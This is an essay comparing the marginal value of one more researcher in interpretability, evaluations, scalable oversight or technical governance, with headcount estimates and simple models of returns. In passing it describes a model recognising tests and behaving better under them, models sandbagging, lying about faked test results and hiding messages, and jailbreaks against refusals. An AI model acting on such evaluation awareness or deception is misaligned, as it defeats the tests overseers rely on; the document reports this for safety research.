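# Where the Next Interpretability Researcher Is Most Useful: Interpretability, Evaluations, Oversight or Governance

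## The choice and the kinds of work it compares

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a large language model follows. They run a simple learning procedure that uses a vast amount of text to adjust billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the model can read its parameters and its activations, the intermediate results it computes between a question and an answer. It is much harder to establish what these numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the mechanisms inside the model that produce its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared the job to biology in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice.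 He said that nobody designed the thing under study, but it still has structure.

Most people who can do interpretability research could instead do other work relevant to AI safety, such as testing models, devising ways to supervise them, or doing technical work for regulators and standards bodies.

Suppose a researcher has spent two years training probes. A probe is a small statistical classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether some concept is present, such as whether a user's request is harmful. She records activations from harmful and harmless requests, fits a classifier as simple as a linear regression to separate them, and tests it on new requests. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for studying the risks of advanced AI, now offers her a job. The offer is realistic. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed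 in June 2026, was for a team that checks whether evaluations of advanced models can be trusted. One of the sample projects was to use probes and similar tools to find misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) that ordinary tests miss.

If she accepts, she can work on several companies' models before release, and her results go to officials and the companies' own safety staff. She gives up the probe research she would otherwise have done, which might have been valuable, since Nanda called it a crucial question whether probes will hold up once people start trying to fool them. Whether the trade is good depends partly on her, and partly on who would take the post if she refused and who picks up her old project.

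### Reading and changing a model's internals

Probes work because models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their activations, which has thousands of dimensions at any one point in the model. Moving the activations along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. Nanda's team tested probes on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The model complied with the harmful requests, but a probe on its activations still identified them as harmful. When his interviewer cited a 99.9% detection rate, Nanda agreed that it was technically true but said people would be more impressed by it than they should be. Few people had yet had the chance to attack a monitor of this kind. The clearest merit of probes is that they are cheap enough for a company to run on every query.

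A steering vector uses the same geometry to change behaviour. The researcher takes the difference between the activations that two contrasting prompts produce, then adds or subtracts it while the model works on something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at distinguishing tests from real use. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to roughly 8%. The correction was partial, and researchers who intervene this way have to rule out that the new behaviour is a side effect of the intervention. Still, people who knew how to work with activations had made a standard test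 partly useful again after it had stopped working.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a model packs far more concepts into its activations than there are numbers in the list, so each number takes part in many concepts. Anthropic and others train a separate network, the sparse autoencoder, on a model's activations to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. They hope that each entry stands for one concept. In a contest at Anthropic to discover a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, a team with sparse autoencoders won easily. But Nanda's team, which spent much of 2024 on the technique, found that probes built on it generally did not cope better with unfamiliar data. In the Sonnet case, sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team now considers them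 useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and has cut back its work on them.

### What people do in each kind of work

Interpretability researchers spend most of their week on experiments. Anthropic has advertised for people to test ideas quickly on toy models, repeat the tests at scale on large ones, build the software for both, and explain the results to colleagues. Activation patching is a typical experiment. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks it about Babe Ruth, and during the second run replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the first. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that part carries the fact. Interpretability researchers produce papers, tools and explanations of particular behaviours, mostly for other researchers and occasionally for a company's safety staff.

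Interpretability researchers are divided between ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model almost completely, and pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever internal tools help with a concrete safety problem. Nanda's team moved from the first to the second. Its members now try the simplest methods before inventing new ones, and they spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that would show whether an insight is real.

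Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs many of them, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement gives a fair picture of the work. The person connects a new model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, runs it on a set of tasks, and reads the transcripts for bugs. They then write up the evaluation for regulators and for the system cards that developers publish with their models, while several other evaluations are under way. The post requires strong software engineering, with research taste as a bonus. Other evaluators make the tests, and an earlier METR advertisement describes that work as designing tasks, checking them against human performance, and measuring how much different ways of prompting and equipping a model change its score.

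The best-known product is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Developers and governments use it. METR's staff acknowledge that the current version is nearly too easy to measure today's models, and that they cannot yet run evaluations fast or reliably enough for regulators to give them a fixed legal role.

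Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind usually calls "amplified oversight", is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies one such task, fact-checking. An AI system trained to check facts was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models, against 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, the people did better, 71.3% to 60.5%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the raters the evidence the system had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. Raters who also saw the verdict and a confidence score relied on them too much. With practice, the raters stopped benefiting even from the evidence alone.

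Producing those figures took weeks of training a model, designing what raters see on screen, recruiting hundreds of paid participants and fitting regressions. Much of that resembles experimental psychology, and none of it requires reading activations. Other oversight researchers work without human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker model judges a stronger model's answer more accurately after a critic has attacked it. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Teams that train models use this work because a judge's ratings become the reward in training.

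Technical governance is technical work that rules and institutions depend on. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, give it three functions: showing where intervention is needed, telling decision-makers which options would work, and building the means to enforce rules or comply with them. They illustrate the need for this work with watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Policymakers like the idea, but it is unclear whether current methods would achieve what they want. Someone in this field might test a watermark, devise a way to verify where a shipment of AI chips has ended up, or turn a vague legal duty into a requirement that an auditor can measure. Regulators, auditors and regulated companies use the results. Unlike the other safety work here, technical governance does not aim to improve an AI system directly.

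These kinds of work overlap. Reuel and colleagues count the assessment of AI systems as part of technical governance. METR's *Careers* page mentions contributions to two standards for evaluation methodology as well as the measurements. At the AI Security Institute, our probe researcher might also review safety cases, a developer's structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, and explain her findings to officials. A job title is therefore a poor guide to the kind of work, and it is better to ask what she would produce and who would act on it.

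### Opportunity cost, the margin and displacement

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. Someone who uses a spare room as a study gives up £500 a month if a lodger would pay that much for it. The opportunity cost of the probe researcher's move is what her next-best year of work would have achieved, not her salary.

Marginal value is what the next person adds, and average value is the total divided by everyone already there. Suppose four cooks serve 100 meals a night, or 25 each. If a fifth joins them at the same stove and the total rises to 108, the average is still almost 22, but the fifth cook has added only 8. A researcher's choice of field depends on what she would add, but if she judges interpretability by its famous successes, she is looking at work that is better than even the average.

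A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if someone else does it better. Suppose an experienced researcher can finish either six probe studies or three evaluations in a year, and a newcomer can finish either two probe studies or two evaluations. The experienced researcher is faster at both, but gives up two probe studies for each evaluation, while the newcomer gives up one. If the organisation needs two evaluations and the newcomer does them, the experienced researcher can finish six probe studies that year. If the experienced researcher does them, the two can finish only four probe studies between them.

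Google DeepMind's team uses "comparative advantage" more loosely, to mean what interpretability researchers do better than other safety researchers. Their list includes working with model internals, explaining in depth why a model did something, finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, and having a scientific mindset, which they concede is hardly unique to the field. But comparative advantage also depends on what the same person would have done instead.

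Displacement is the part of a hire's contribution that the next-best candidate would have made anyway. The offer described earlier can illustrate this with invented units of usefulness. In a year at the Institute, the researcher would contribute 10 and the runner-up 7. In her present job she contributes 6, and her replacement would contribute 4. Counting only her own contributions, she gains 4 by moving. Counting the other two people as well, the move adds 3 at the Institute and loses 2 at her old job, for a net gain of 1. If the Institute would otherwise have left the post empty, the net gain is 8. These figures still leave out what the runner-up and the replacement would otherwise have done with their year. Nobody has a scale for measuring these units, but the example shows that the gain from a move depends on who else would fill each job as well as on the researcher.

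### Why a researcher, a team lead and a funder may disagree

The researcher can take only one job at a time. The post exists whether or not she applies, so her choice depends heavily on who would fill it otherwise. Fit matters too, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes it as probably the main determinant of a person's impact in such roles. Pay also matters. The Institute expected to fill its post at £85,000 to £95,000, and METR advertised its post at $286,000 to $503,000.

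Most of the people a team lead assigns to posts already work for him. If the probe researcher leaves for another organisation, he bears the loss and others benefit, so he can reasonably resist a move that is good overall. This conflict is weaker inside a large company. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists separate teams for interpretability, amplified oversight and risk assessment at Google DeepMind. A lead with authority over more than one of them can move a person without losing her.

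A funder pays for posts that might not otherwise exist, so it worries less about the runner-up for a job than about whether another funder would have paid for it. Salaries determine how much work a funder can buy. At METR's advertised rates, a million dollars covers between two and three and a half years of one person's work, before overheads. A funder can also back several approaches at once, including a long shot that no single researcher would want to stake a career on. The choice depends, too, on how soon the work must produce results. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive much later could accept every fact in the team's account and still fund slower, more basic research.

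All three need answers to the same four questions, and the order matters because each answer feeds the next.

1. How many people already do each kind of work? The value of an extra person usually falls as a field fills, so the count comes first.
2. What would one more person add? This is where the claim that interpretability already has too many people has to be tested against the work itself.
3. How much of an interpretability researcher's skill carries over? An unfilled need in evaluations is no reason to move someone who would take two years to become useful there.
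4. Is the limit money, researchers, or experienced people to supervise them? If there is no money for another salary, or nobody to train a newcomer, one more willing researcher changes little.

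## How to count the people in each kind of work

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so any headcount has to be estimated from public information. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) searched for organisations that work on AI safety, recorded when each began, and gave each a single label such as "Interpretability" or "Evals". He estimated each organisation's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half-time make one FTE. He based these estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and told a reader that each was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

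He arrived at about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100. His technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs between them, and leaving out the three that closed in 2024 brings the total to 604. Adding up the rows label by label gives this picture:

| Label | Active FTEs | Share of 604 | Largest entries |
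|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 |
| Evals | 100 | 17% | AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| LLM safety | 82 | 14% | OpenAI 15 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind 30, Apart Research 30 |
| All other labels | 110 | 18% | David Krueger's group at Cambridge 15 |

Goodfire is a start-up that builds interpretability tools, Transluce makes open tools for explaining AI systems, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. On these figures, interpretability has somewhat more people than evaluations, but that ordering depends heavily on one row.

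### What a single label hides

All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, though only one of the thirteen safety teams Arb Research lists there is called Interpretability. The others include teams for evaluations, scalable alignment and control (keeping a model useful even if it is trying to subvert its overseers). Without Anthropic, the interpretability total drops from 122 to 82, or from about 20% of the field to 14%, and evaluations becomes the larger group.

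The opposite mistake affects the count for Google DeepMind. McAleese told a reader that his figures include Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team there, but all 30 of the company's FTEs are labelled miscellaneous. Counting all 30 as interpretability, while still counting Anthropic's FTEs that way, would give 152 FTEs, or 25%. Depending on how the two companies are labelled, interpretability's share can therefore range from one in seven to one in four. Neither extreme is right, because both companies do several kinds of safety work.

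McAleese puts scalable oversight in the miscellaneous category, along with jailbreaks, robustness to attack and anything else that is hard to place. The 190 counted there also include staff at organisations that mainly support other people's research, such as the training programme MATS (20 FTEs) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10), so oversight researchers can't be counted separately from the table.

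His two lists don't count technical governance separately. The AI Security Institute appears in the technical table with 50 FTEs and again in the non-technical table with 25. The non-technical table labels 223 FTEs "governance", at organisations ranging from the European AI Office, with 50, to the AI Policy Institute, with one. Some of these people turn legal duties into tests, and others draft policy or campaign. To count the technical people at regulators and standards bodies, a reader would have to check each organisation.

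### Who is missing

Several readers told McAleese that his total was too low. One was surprised by how few safety researchers he listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had relied on the companies' research agendas and publications, had counted teams working full-time on safety, and might be underestimating both companies because they had grown so quickly. He added that many employees may do some safety work without belonging to a safety team. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A third noticed that the table counted Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. It now appears once, with 30.

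A reader raised a more general objection after comparing the new dataset with the old one. In 2022 McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 at under 50, but in 2025 he put the number for the same year at over 100. The reader suggested that each time McAleese looked, he found people who had already been in the field for years. If so, he was presumably still missing people, and the reader guessed that the count was too low by 50–100%, which would make the true total about 900 to 1,200. McAleese called this a good observation but gave two other reasons for the change: he had included more organisations, and he had changed his assumption about how large organisations used to be. The changed assumption explains part of the gap without implying that anyone is missing today, but the longer list of organisations is consistent with the reader's theory.

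Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from March 2026, gives a separate estimate for the large companies from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. McAleese lists 85 FTEs for the first three companies together and does not include xAI.

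Part of the difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai counted people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, as well as people with generic titles, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the figures were too low. They would not supply their own figures, so nobody can check the complaint, and companies have an interest in a large number. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts Anthropic's total staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. On that basis, 119 people would be about 5% of the company.

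The Glass.ai figure also changes how to read Anthropic's row in the table. If the company has at least 119 safety staff, 40 interpretability researchers is plausible, and the mistake may be that the table leaves out the other 79 people. Adding them would leave interpretability at 122 FTEs and raise the total to 683, for a share of 18%. The recount above, which takes all 40 out of interpretability, therefore tests how much the label matters and should not be read as a better estimate.

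Universities are the other large gap. About 130 of the 604 FTEs belong to university groups, against 90 at four big developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta). The rest are at nonprofits, start-ups, training programmes and government bodies. Only two university groups have the interpretability label, David Bau's with 12 FTEs and Max Tegmark's with five. A count that starts from a list of safety organisations will miss professors who study model internals in ordinary computer science departments. In an earlier comment on the forum thread *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, McAleese wrote that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the newer organisations, and that the real number could be much higher.

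The missing people make the shares uncertain as well as the total. They probably work mostly at large companies and universities, which do a different mix of work from METR or the AI Security Institute.

### How fast the numbers grow

McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. At 21%, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years, and the 604 FTEs in September 2025 would grow to about 730 a year later. He puts growth in non-technical work at roughly 30% a year. One reader thought that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, technical safety is becoming a smaller share of AI research even as it grows.

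McAleese's growth rate is less reliable than his headcount because he had only present-day sizes and assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Overstating the early years flattens the curve, so actual growth was probably faster than 21% a year. His counts of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from searching more thoroughly the second time.

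The same assumption makes comparisons of growth by kind of work unreliable. Six of the ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2024. With sizes held constant, interpretability grows from 65 FTEs in 2023 to 122 in 2024, and evaluations grow from zero in 2022 to 100 in 2023, when all three organisations with that label started. Those jumps reflect when the organisations were founded, and many of the people they hired may already have been doing the same work elsewhere.

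Arb Research also says the field is growing by around 20% a year. It doesn't explain how it got the figure, so the agreement with McAleese adds little confidence.

### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety sorts the work into some 70 agendas, which are clusters of papers and people with similar methods or aims, and estimates a range of FTEs for most of them. A company can appear under every agenda it pursues, which avoids the problem of giving it a single label. Arb Research says its team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly covered work that had already produced papers or posts. It explains how the team collected papers but not how the team estimated FTEs. A reader from the company AE Studio reported that three papers in the company's entry were listed under titles that did not exist, although the links led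 to real work.

Arb Research lists fourteen agendas under white-box safety, its name for interpretability. The largest is reverse engineering, which breaks a model into parts and tries to describe what each computes, at 100–200 FTEs. Sparse coding, which includes the sparse autoencoders described earlier, has 50–100, and so does monitoring concepts inside a model. The fourteen ranges add up to 384–934 FTEs.

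That sum is not a headcount, because Arb Research lists many people under several agendas. Neel Nanda is listed under pragmatic interpretability, "other interpretability" and model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training. The entry for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither can be working full-time on probes, so the names show who is associated with an idea but are little guide to who does the work. The list for "other interpretability" opens with the same seven names, and both entries have the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs. Adding the two would quite possibly count one group of people twice.

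Twelve of the agendas are evaluations. Ten have a range, from 1–10 FTEs for tests of whether models can hide messages in their output to 30–80 for tests of deception. The other two, capability evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), are listed only as "100+". The lower ends add up to 361, close to interpretability's 384. Some people appear more than once here too, such as METR's Thomas Kwa, Beth Barnes and Joel Becker, who are listed under both capability and autonomy evaluations. Nobody knows whether the overlap is greater among evaluators or interpretability researchers, so the difference between 361 and 384 doesn't show which field has more people. McAleese's 122 and 100, though flawed, are also fairly close. Neither source supports the idea that interpretability has several times as many people as evaluations, which matters when someone argues that interpretability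 is crowded and the next hire should go elsewhere.

Scalable oversight looks tiny by comparison. Arb Research estimates 2–20 FTEs for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model's feedback trains a stronger one, and 1–10 for using AI systems to supervise the improvement of other AI systems. It gives no estimate for debate, but names people working on it, including researchers at Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. Two other agendas, automated explanations of models (15–30) and training models to report on their own internals (2–20), could count as either oversight or interpretability. Arb lists Transluce under automated explanations, whereas McAleese labels it an interpretability organisation.

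The number of people working on oversight depends heavily on what counts as oversight. Most AI companies have teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training, often by rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer. Arb Research calls this iterative alignment and puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", nearly as many people as McAleese found in the whole technical field. Oversight could be one of the largest kinds of safety work if it includes research on improving the feedback in that process, but it may be the smallest if it includes only debate and similar methods. A funder who hears that oversight is neglected would need to know which definition the speaker is using.

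Technical governance is again missing. Arb Research deliberately leaves out policy, standards and legislation, so neither source shows how many people do technical work for rule-makers.

### Rules for a usable count

A better count would classify people by what each of them produces, rather than by their organisation. For example, Arb Research lists as evaluation work a report by Joseph Bloom and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, who used white-box methods to investigate sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests. McAleese's table includes these researchers in the Institute's 50 evaluators. Someone counting the people who can work with activations would want them under interpretability, while someone counting the people who test models for the government would want them under evaluations. Recording both method and purpose lets readers use whichever grouping their decision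 requires.

Labour researchers have had a similar problem counting the wider AI workforce. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures often lump together AI-related roles that need quite different skills. It identifies AI development jobs specifically and estimates how many people in the United States hold them.

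Each person should be counted once, with anyone who does two kinds of work divided between them according to time spent. Suppose an evaluation organisation has six researchers. Two build probes full-time, three write test tasks full-time, and one splits her year equally between the two. Classifying everyone by the type of organisation gives six evaluators and no interpretability researchers. Counting the sixth researcher in both groups gives three interpretability researchers and four evaluators, a total of seven. Dividing her time gives 2.5 full-time equivalents in interpretability and 3.5 in evaluations.

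This takes more work than reading team pages, but classifying a sample would give a useful estimate. Suppose someone drew 200 names at random from a list of 600 and classified each from the past year's papers and job descriptions. If a fifth turned out to do interpretability, the true share on the list would probably be within about five percentage points of that. Asking the researchers themselves would be more accurate, since publications lag behind a change of job or project. Any gaps in the list would carry over to the sample, and people in universities and large companies would still be the most likely to be missing.

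**Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability should be counted separately.** Arb Research lists 100–200 FTEs for reverse engineering and 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability, which at face value makes ambitious work more than three times as large. But the pragmatic entry describes work with probes and steering, most of which is listed under other entries. Adding activation engineering (20–100), concept monitoring (50–100) and lie detection (10–50) raises the pragmatic range to 110–310, before removing people counted more than once. Pragmatic work could then be about as large as ambitious work, or larger. It is better to classify people by the aim of their current project than by technique, because a researcher may train sparse autoencoders either to map a whole model or to find out why it failed one test. The aim has to be current because a team can switch from one kind of work to the other,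 as Nanda's did, and keep many of the same skills.

**A headcount needs a date and a description of who is included.** In June 2026, one page of the AI Security Institute's website listed "100+ technical staff" while another still said "over 30". McAleese's September 2025 figure for the Institute's evaluators was 50. All three could have been right when written. They also measure different things, since the Institute's technical staff include people who work on debate and other alignment research as well as on tests. The figures for METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire in the table are guesses from September 2025. It would be a mistake to update them by adding 21%, because that is the average growth for the field, and a single organisation can double in a year or lose a team to a competitor.

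## What one more interpretability researcher adds

A headcount shows how crowded a field is, but comparing two possible hires also requires an assumption about how a field's output grows with its staff. The simplest is that each doubling of the staff adds the same amount of output, because the first people take the most promising projects and later ones choose from what is left. A field with N people then produces w × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm and w is a weight for the field's importance. The next person adds about w/N.

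McAleese counts 122 FTEs in interpretability and 100 in evaluations. If both fields have an importance weight of 100, the next interpretability researcher adds 0.82 and the next evaluator adds 1. The interpretability hire is worth more only if interpretability is over 1.22 times as important, meaning that doubling its staff would be worth more than 1.22 times as much as doubling the evaluation staff.

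The threshold is always the ratio of the two headcounts, so it changes whenever someone relabels an organisation.

| Count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's labels | 122 | 100 | 1.22 |
| The same, without Anthropic's 40 | 82 | 100 | 0.82 |
| The same, with Google DeepMind's 30 added | 152 | 100 | 1.52 |
| Arb Research, sum of the lower estimates | 384 | 361 | 1.06 |

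Someone who thinks either interpretability or evaluations is twice as important as the other should favour that field on every row. The choice of count matters only to people whose estimates fall in between, and few of them could defend an estimate to the nearest 20%. An imbalance of this size would also do little harm. If the two fields were equally important, the best split of McAleese's 222 people would be 111 each. Moving 11 people from interpretability to evaluations would raise the combined total by about 1 unit, as much as one additional evaluator would add.

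The logarithm is a guess. The threshold would be 1.10 instead of 1.22 if the next person's value were inversely proportional to the square root of the headcount, and 1.49 if it were inversely proportional to the square of the headcount.

### Where the model fails

The formula gives absurd results for very small fields. It implies that a second person in a field of one adds as much as 122 newcomers would add to an equally important field of 122. In practice, the second person may add little until the group is large enough to build shared tools and run a serious experiment. After that, each newcomer may add more than the last for a while. Some of the oversight agendas in Arb Research's review have between one and ten people, so w/N is a poor guide to them.

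Ambitious interpretability may also have increasing returns because a partial explanation of a model may be worth little and a complete one a great deal. A new researcher would then matter only by making a complete explanation more likely. The work of 100 researchers could seem wasted until shortly before the field succeeded.

The model also assumes that every researcher has average productivity. If the probe researcher with the job offer would be 1.5 times as productive in interpretability as in evaluations, her threshold falls from 1.22 to 0.81. How much of her skill would carry over to evaluations therefore matters as much as the headcount of either field.

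Some work serves more than one field. Interpretability researchers produced the steering vector that partly repaired Anthropic's alignment tests, but it benefited evaluations. If the two fields are equally important, an interpretability researcher can close the gap between 0.82 and 1 with by-products that help evaluations 18% as much as a full-time evaluator would.

### Why people choose interpretability

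Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that too many newcomers were entering the field. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie worried that rejected applicants lost their motivation. He admitted that he had steered too many of his own students towards interpretability.

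These figures describe trainees in 2023, and a short course favours projects that one person can finish on a small model. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented, and the 2025 headcounts of working staff show a share far below 14 out of 16. His evidence better supports the claim that interpretability posts attract many applicants. If so, a junior researcher who takes a job may add little, even if the field badly needs the post, because the runner-up would probably have been nearly as good.

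Segerie thought the opportunity cost of interpretability work could be huge, especially for researchers at big companies. He preferred technical work for governance, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, attacks on models to expose their weaknesses, and ways of supervising models that reason in readable English. But he didn't argue for these alternatives at length, and his argument depends on how valuable they are. He made an exception for anyone with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability.

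Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the opposite in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that companies should put more resources into the field and that, among academics and independent researchers, "we need many more". He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but feared that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. More researchers might close that gap. He added that much of the work needs little computing power, so universities can do it.

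Amodei had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic was hiring for its own interpretability team and investing in interpretability start-ups. The larger problem is that he compared interpretability with model releases, which get far more attention. That comparison is a good reason for a company to move engineers from building models to studying them, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between interpretability and evaluations. A short deadline raises the value of both, and it raises the value of evaluations more if interpretability will not be ready in time.

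A third explanation for the field's popularity is commercial. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short post by plex, compares interpretability to the American space race, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggests that interpretability thrives for a similar reason, because companies can use knowledge of a model's internals to make it more efficient. It adds that training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs, which are an unreliable sign of usefulness.

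Commenters disputed both halves of the analogy. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and that NASA mostly adapted rockets the military already had. Another thought interpretability had not yet led to a major advance in AI capabilities that would not have happened anyway. This commenter believed the field was popular because researchers can define a project, make progress and quickly find out whether it worked, which is rarely true of other alignment research. A third replied that Chris Olah, who pioneered mechanistic interpretability, had changed the way many engineers think about neural networks, and that such influence is hard to trace.

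The commenters' most plausible commercial explanation was that interpretability teaches the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer, so a young researcher can try it without harming her prospects elsewhere. Other commenters doubted that companies run interpretability teams to train future product staff. The author later accepted that the commenters had raised other reasons for the field's dominance but mostly stood by the original claim. If career value does attract people, the field will tend to grow past the point where the next person would be as useful there as elsewhere, because applicants also weigh their own prospects. This explanation includes no estimate of how far past that point the field has gone.

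### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent years trying to reverse-engineer models, has made the most detailed case against that approach. By December 2025 it had concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, for several technical reasons. Models spread concepts across layers as well as within them. They increasingly work through long chains of sampled text, conversations with many turns, and calls to outside tools, so an explanation of one step covers little of what they do. When a researcher disables one component, others compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component was doing. Some researchers build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the leading systems.

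The team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help it perform. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. Nanda and his colleagues are content to leave the tail unexplained if they can limit the harm it does.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows how a field can put too much effort into a useful tool. It adopted the technique hoping to make any set of activations readable, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a limited number of dictionary entries. Better designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the result to be useful. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The team later thought it had learned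 little about its original question in the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that drew many researchers to the method.

Tests with a practical outcome were more informative. Besides giving weak results with probes, sparse autoencoders did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). Another group found them better than the alternatives at spotting personal information, though not when the data was only in English. Google DeepMind's team cut the work because it did not seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment". That is a judgement about adding more researchers, and the first twenty people on sparse autoencoders may have been well worth having even if the next twenty were not.

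The team now organises its work around proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that give evidence of progress towards a goal researchers can't yet study directly. If the goal is to detect deception in future systems, for instance, the task might be to catch current models lying about having faked a test result. The team warns that a bad proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss a careful liar.

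The team concludes that one more interpretability researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on safety-relevant tasks with modern models than by pursuing complete understanding. It does not ask researchers already pursuing complete understanding to stop. But it expects open-ended science to attract more people than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it, so it wants the next researcher to lean towards safety-relevant tasks. Members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to keep, and they accept that the largest discoveries may come from it.

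The team says it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded, and under the w/N model the answer depends on what counts as pragmatic interpretability. The midpoints of Arb Research's ranges are about 150 FTEs for reverse-engineering and 45 for pragmatic interpretability, so ambitious work would have to be more than 3.3 times as important to deserve the next person. If probes, steering and lie detection count as pragmatic, that group's midpoint rises to about 210 and the threshold falls to 0.71. The team's advice looks safe under the first count, but under the second, someone who thinks ambitious work is slightly less important could still send the next person there.

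The advice also fits some people better than others. Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which produced the evaluation-awareness result, explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. That project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Google DeepMind's team attributes the group's success partly to unusually good research judgement and partly to being among the first to study the internals of each new model. The team doubts that most of its readers have either advantage.

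### When a simpler method will do

Segerie objected more radically that anything people hope to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. His example was the discovery that models can suddenly gain an ability during training. Researchers found this by measuring performance, and later used interpretability to match the jump to the appearance of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. He predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced finding deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would deserve much of the credit.

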